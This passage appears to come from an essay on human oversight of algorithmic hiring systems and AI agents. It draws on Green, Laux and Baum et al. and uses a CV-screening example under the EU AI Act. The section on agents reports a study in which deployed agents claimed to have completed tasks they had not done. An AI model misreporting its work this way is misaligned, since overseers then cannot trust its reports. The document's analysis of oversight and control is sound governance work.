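| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm mostly or entirely decides | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit |

In the CV example, checking for a forklift licence needs little discretion, so a well-tested program could do it with little human involvement. Deciding whether a "materials coordinator" has the right experience to run a warehouse takes more discretion. Under Green's scheme, a recruiter would make that decision without the software unless research showed that the software helped her. A single recommendation to reject combines both judgements, so the employer might do better to buy only the licence check.

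The agency would also have to show that people can work with the algorithm. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public to find problems, followed by laboratory tests with the professionals who would use the system. The agency would then need a plan for monitoring their decisions in practice. Until it produced this evidence, everyone would assume the oversight didn't work. None of the policies Green surveyed required such tests before use.

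Green's example of public approval is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the City Council's permission to use surveillance technology. They must first publish a report, which the council discusses at a public meeting. A private employer has no equivalent, but it could give its report to workers' representatives and publish a summary for applicants.

An agency that can't justify its algorithm may go back to slow or prejudiced human decisions. Green replies that an agency can reject an algorithm and still make other reforms. That is true, but those reforms need evidence too, and the written report would be fairer if it compared the algorithm with the best realistic alternative.

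### Designing oversight around distrust

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, supports much of Green's approach but thinks evidence can settle only some questions. Deaths and injuries are uncontroversial measures of safety, but people disagree about what a fair decision is. A report full of test results could therefore make judgements about fairness seem more certain than they are. Laux also thought that reading the Commission's proposal for the AI Act as requiring empirical tests of oversight would go too far.

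Laux's own proposals assume that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives. He borrows an idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Citizens can risk trusting a government partly because they can vote it out or take it to court. Laux applies this idea to people who influence a decision as it is made, such as a recruiter reviewing a CV, and to people who check it later, such as an auditor reading the logs.

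He proposes six principles: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited powers for each institution, accountability through courts and appeals, and transparency. Periodical mandates would mean rotating auditors, because an auditor who hopes for repeat business may go easy on a client. Limited powers would mean that separate bodies check one another. In the CV example, the recruitment department shouldn't choose the auditor who checks its recruiters, and the auditor should change every few years.

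The principles can conflict. Laux notes that rotation may remove auditors just as they become good at the job. Groups can also amplify their members' errors. He thinks the Act's two-person rule for biometric identification should require a third person if its purpose is to make checks more competent, because two people are almost always too few to gain much from pooling their judgements.

These proposals come from political theory, and Laux intends them mainly for public institutions. They are still useful to an employer because they don't depend on finding an ideal overseer. One drawback he doesn't discuss is that a recruiter may reasonably take less care if three colleagues check her work, so the employer should use such layers of review where a mistake would do serious damage.

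### What review does besides catching errors

A rejected applicant may want a person to consider her case even if that person would reach the same decision. Green accepts part of this argument. He agrees that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethical questions or depends on context, and he cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. This is a good reason to let people make such decisions, but it doesn't justify nominal review, because having a recruiter accept the software's rejection after eight seconds is no more respectful to the applicant than leaving the decision to the software.

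Wilson and colleagues draw on work about lethal military systems that treats dignity and responsibility as problems for "meaningful human control". They see the same problems in healthcare and finance, where having a person present doesn't guarantee dignity or responsibility.

Review also gives people someone to object to. An applicant can tell a recruiter that her licence was on page two, and the recruiter can change the result. That only requires a person who can listen and has the power to act, so the employer could hear objections through appeals without having anyone approve 8,000 rejections. The manager who chose the system can answer for it, so responsibility doesn't require someone to approve every case either.

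A stronger reply to Green is that catching only some errors still helps. Gaube and colleagues measure effectiveness by how much oversight reduces harm, and by that standard review can be effective even if it misses most errors. If recruiters catch 100 of the 400 wrong rejections, 100 people get an interview they would otherwise have missed.

Whether this answers Green depends on what the employer would do without reviewers. In the earlier test results, reviewers saved 200 suitable applicants whom the system alone would have rejected. This is a benefit if the employer would use the system anyway. But if the employer buys the system only because reviewers make it seem safe, it wrongly rejects 40 more people than recruiters working alone would.

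### Where case-by-case review fails

Some failures of review have little to do with the reviewer's skill, so better training won't fix them.

A system may act before anyone can read its output. Suppose the software interviews applicants by chat and rejects some of them within seconds. The employer could promise every applicant an answer within three days and hold the rejections until then. An overseer who noticed on Tuesday that the software had misread Monday's applications could then cancel the rejections before they were sent. The delay helps only if someone checks the results during those three days. For an insulin pump, even a short delay could be dangerous, so the designers should limit what the software may do, for instance by setting a maximum dose.

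Other errors are visible only across many decisions. Suppose 5,000 women and 5,000 men apply each month, and the system recommends rejecting 82% of the women and 78% of the men. A reviewer can't detect this gap from a single CV, or reliably from one day's figures, because with 250 women and 250 men, a difference of four percentage points could easily be chance. Over a month, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a million times.

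The employer needs a statistical audit to find such a gap. Gaube and colleagues also treat fairness between groups as something to monitor over many decisions. Women and men may apply for different jobs, so the gap doesn't prove discrimination, and the audit should compare applicants for the same vacancies. A panel could then read a sample of similar CVs from both groups. If the system is at fault, the supplier has to change it. A recruiter trying to close the gap case by case would have to guess which women the system had treated unfairly.

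Review also fails when the overseer cannot judge the output. For example, software might predict from a recorded interview that an applicant will leave within two years. The recruiter can watch the recording, but she can't tell from it whether the prediction is right. Green notes that organisations often adopt algorithms because they predict better than people do, and then ask the same people to check the predictions. The employer could compare predictions with what happened to the applicants it hired, but it would never learn how long the others would have stayed. The employer should withdraw the tool unless the supplier can replace the prediction with something a recruiter can verify.

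Finally, a correction may come too late to undo the harm. An appeal works well when the organisation can restore what the person lost, such as a benefit that a council wrongly refused. It works badly for a rejected job applicant if someone else has already started the job. Green adds that people may lack the means to appeal and that a remedy can take a long time.

The employer could let applicants appeal before a rejection takes effect. It would send each applicant the provisional result and the main reason for it, allow seven days for corrections, and keep the vacancy open. If a mistake could lead to something worse, such as an arrest, a week to object isn't a realistic safeguard. The organisation should bar the system from triggering the action, or not use it for that purpose.

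These substitutes can form part of oversight under Article 14, but they don't count as human involvement under Article 22 of the GDPR. Unless an exception in that article applies, the employer must either combine them with real human review or stop using the system in rejection decisions.

### AI agents

AI agents make case-by-case review harder still, because they take many linked actions toward a goal without asking permission for each one. Suppose an agent takes 12 actions, such as requesting missing documents, checking licences and booking interviews, for each of the employer's 500 applicants a day. Spending ten seconds on each of the 6,000 actions would take a recruiter almost 17 hours. If each action had a 99% chance of being right and errors were independent, about 57 applicants a day would still experience at least one mistake.

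*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that more reviewers wouldn't solve the problem. Its example is an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for a research leader. If she approves every action, she loses the benefit of having an agent. If she only reviews overall patterns afterwards, some of the harm has already happened. The agent might decline each meeting for a good reason, yet over a week most of the people it turns away could be students who need supervision.

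They propose adding anticipatory oversight, one of the corrective roles in Baum and Laux's scheme. Before the agent starts work, a person writes an agenda that covers the agent's purposes, the actions it may take, the values it should weigh and the situations in which it must hand over to a person. Afterwards she inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. A manager does something similar when she delegates to an employee, but she can check in conversation whether the employee has understood. The person overseeing an agent can't rely on that, so she has to spell out more of her expectations.

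The agenda could allow the recruitment agent to request documents and propose interview times, but not to send rejections or contact former employers. It could also bar the agent from treating a career break as a weakness. The agent would have to hand over to a recruiter when an applicant asked for a disability adjustment, or when two documents gave different dates. A person would still handle those cases, so anticipatory oversight supplements review rather than replacing it.

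Baum and colleagues set three requirements for the technology and link them to the abilities that Article 14(4) requires for overseers.

| Requirement | What the overseer can do | Linked part of Article 14(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectability | Compare a whole series of the agent's actions with the agenda | (a) understanding and monitoring the system |
| Articulability | Write the agenda as reasons with exceptions, and not just as fixed rules | (c) interpreting the output |
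| Modifiability, together with limits on the agent | Change the agenda reliably, and have the agent hand over or stop | (d) and (e) overriding, reversing and stopping |

Articulability, which concerns the instructions a person gives the agent, is only loosely linked to point (c), which concerns the output she receives. The proposal also has no counterpart to point (b), on automation bias. This gap matters because someone who inspects an agent's work may rely too much on the agent's own account of it. Baum and colleagues cite a study of deployed agents in which some reported completing tasks that they had not completed. The employer's inspector should therefore check independent records, such as the emails that applicants received.

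It is also unclear who must carry out anticipatory oversight. Baum and colleagues assume by default that it is the deployer, because of its duties under Article 26. But Article 14 would require providers to build agents that people can oversee in this way, and providers might supply default agendas and handover rules. It is also unclear whether writing an agenda could count as a substantial modification under Article 25. If it did, an employer that wrote one to oversee its agent properly could take on a provider's duties.

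The proposal's account of responsibility covers one person supervising one or more agents. Baum and colleagues say that extending it to an institution, or to several people who share the oversight, would take further work. This limit affects an employer with five recruiters who share the oversight. The employer could start by naming one person to approve every change to the agenda.

Baum and colleagues argue that organisations should defer high-risk uses of agents until the technology meets the three requirements, and they think current systems probably don't. They leave open whether going ahead would also breach Article 14, since that depends on each system's risks, autonomy and context. Their proposal is philosophical, and they haven't tested it. Until someone does, the employer would be wise to limit its agent to actions a recruiter can easily reverse.

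### Deciding whether to use the system

Human-in-command oversight needs a procedure for refusing a system or ending its use. Without one, the head of recruitment may formally have that power but never have occasion to use it. Baum and colleagues argue that the person who sets an agent's conditions owes affected people an explanation even if she did nothing wrong. The same principle could apply to whoever approves the CV-screening system. She should be able to tell a rejected applicant why the employer uses it, rather than leave the explanation to a recruiter who had no say in the decision.

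The employer should give this decision to someone who didn't propose the purchase. If the head of recruitment chose the software, another senior manager should decide. Laux advises building in distrust, so a second person outside recruitment, such as the compliance officer, should also be able to suspend the system on their own. Both should have to agree before it is restarted, so that one enthusiastic manager can't keep a faulty system running.

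Before the purchase, the decision-maker should receive a report on how well recruiters do with and without the system, including results for different groups of applicants. The report should also identify any harm the employer couldn't undo. Missing evidence should count against the system. Before she sees the figures, she should set the limits for acceptable results and agree on what will happen if the results fall inside or outside them.

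| What the evidence shows | Decision |
|---|---|
| Recruiters decide better with the system than without it, and no group is clearly worse off | Use the system with human review |
| Recruiters miss one kind of error, such as misread two-column CVs | Keep those applications out of the system until the supplier fixes the fault |
| Recruiters miss too many errors of every kind despite having enough time | Return to human decisions while the supplier improves the system |
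| An unexplained gap between groups remains after an audit | Suspend the system until someone finds the cause |
| Nobody can establish which outputs are wrong | Don't use the system for this decision |

In the first row, the meaning of "better" depends on how many times worse a wrongful rejection is than an unnecessary interview, and tests can't settle that. The decision-maker should write down the figure she used so that workers' representatives and applicants can dispute it.

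Her approval should expire after 12 months, and the employer should stop using the system unless she renews it. She should review the decision sooner if the supplier changes the scoring model, the employer wants to use the system for a new kind of job, recruiters' workload rises, or a test result falls outside the limits. If approval continued until someone objected, a busy manager could leave a poor system in place for years by doing nothing.

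She can end the system's use only if the employer can still recruit without it. An employer that has dismissed most of its recruiters and signed a five-year contract has very little choice but to keep using the system. It should negotiate a right to leave the contract and keep enough trained staff, or an agency agreement, to handle urgent vacancies. It could also recruit without the system for one week a year to test the fallback and collect new figures, before the next renewal, on how well recruiters decide alone.
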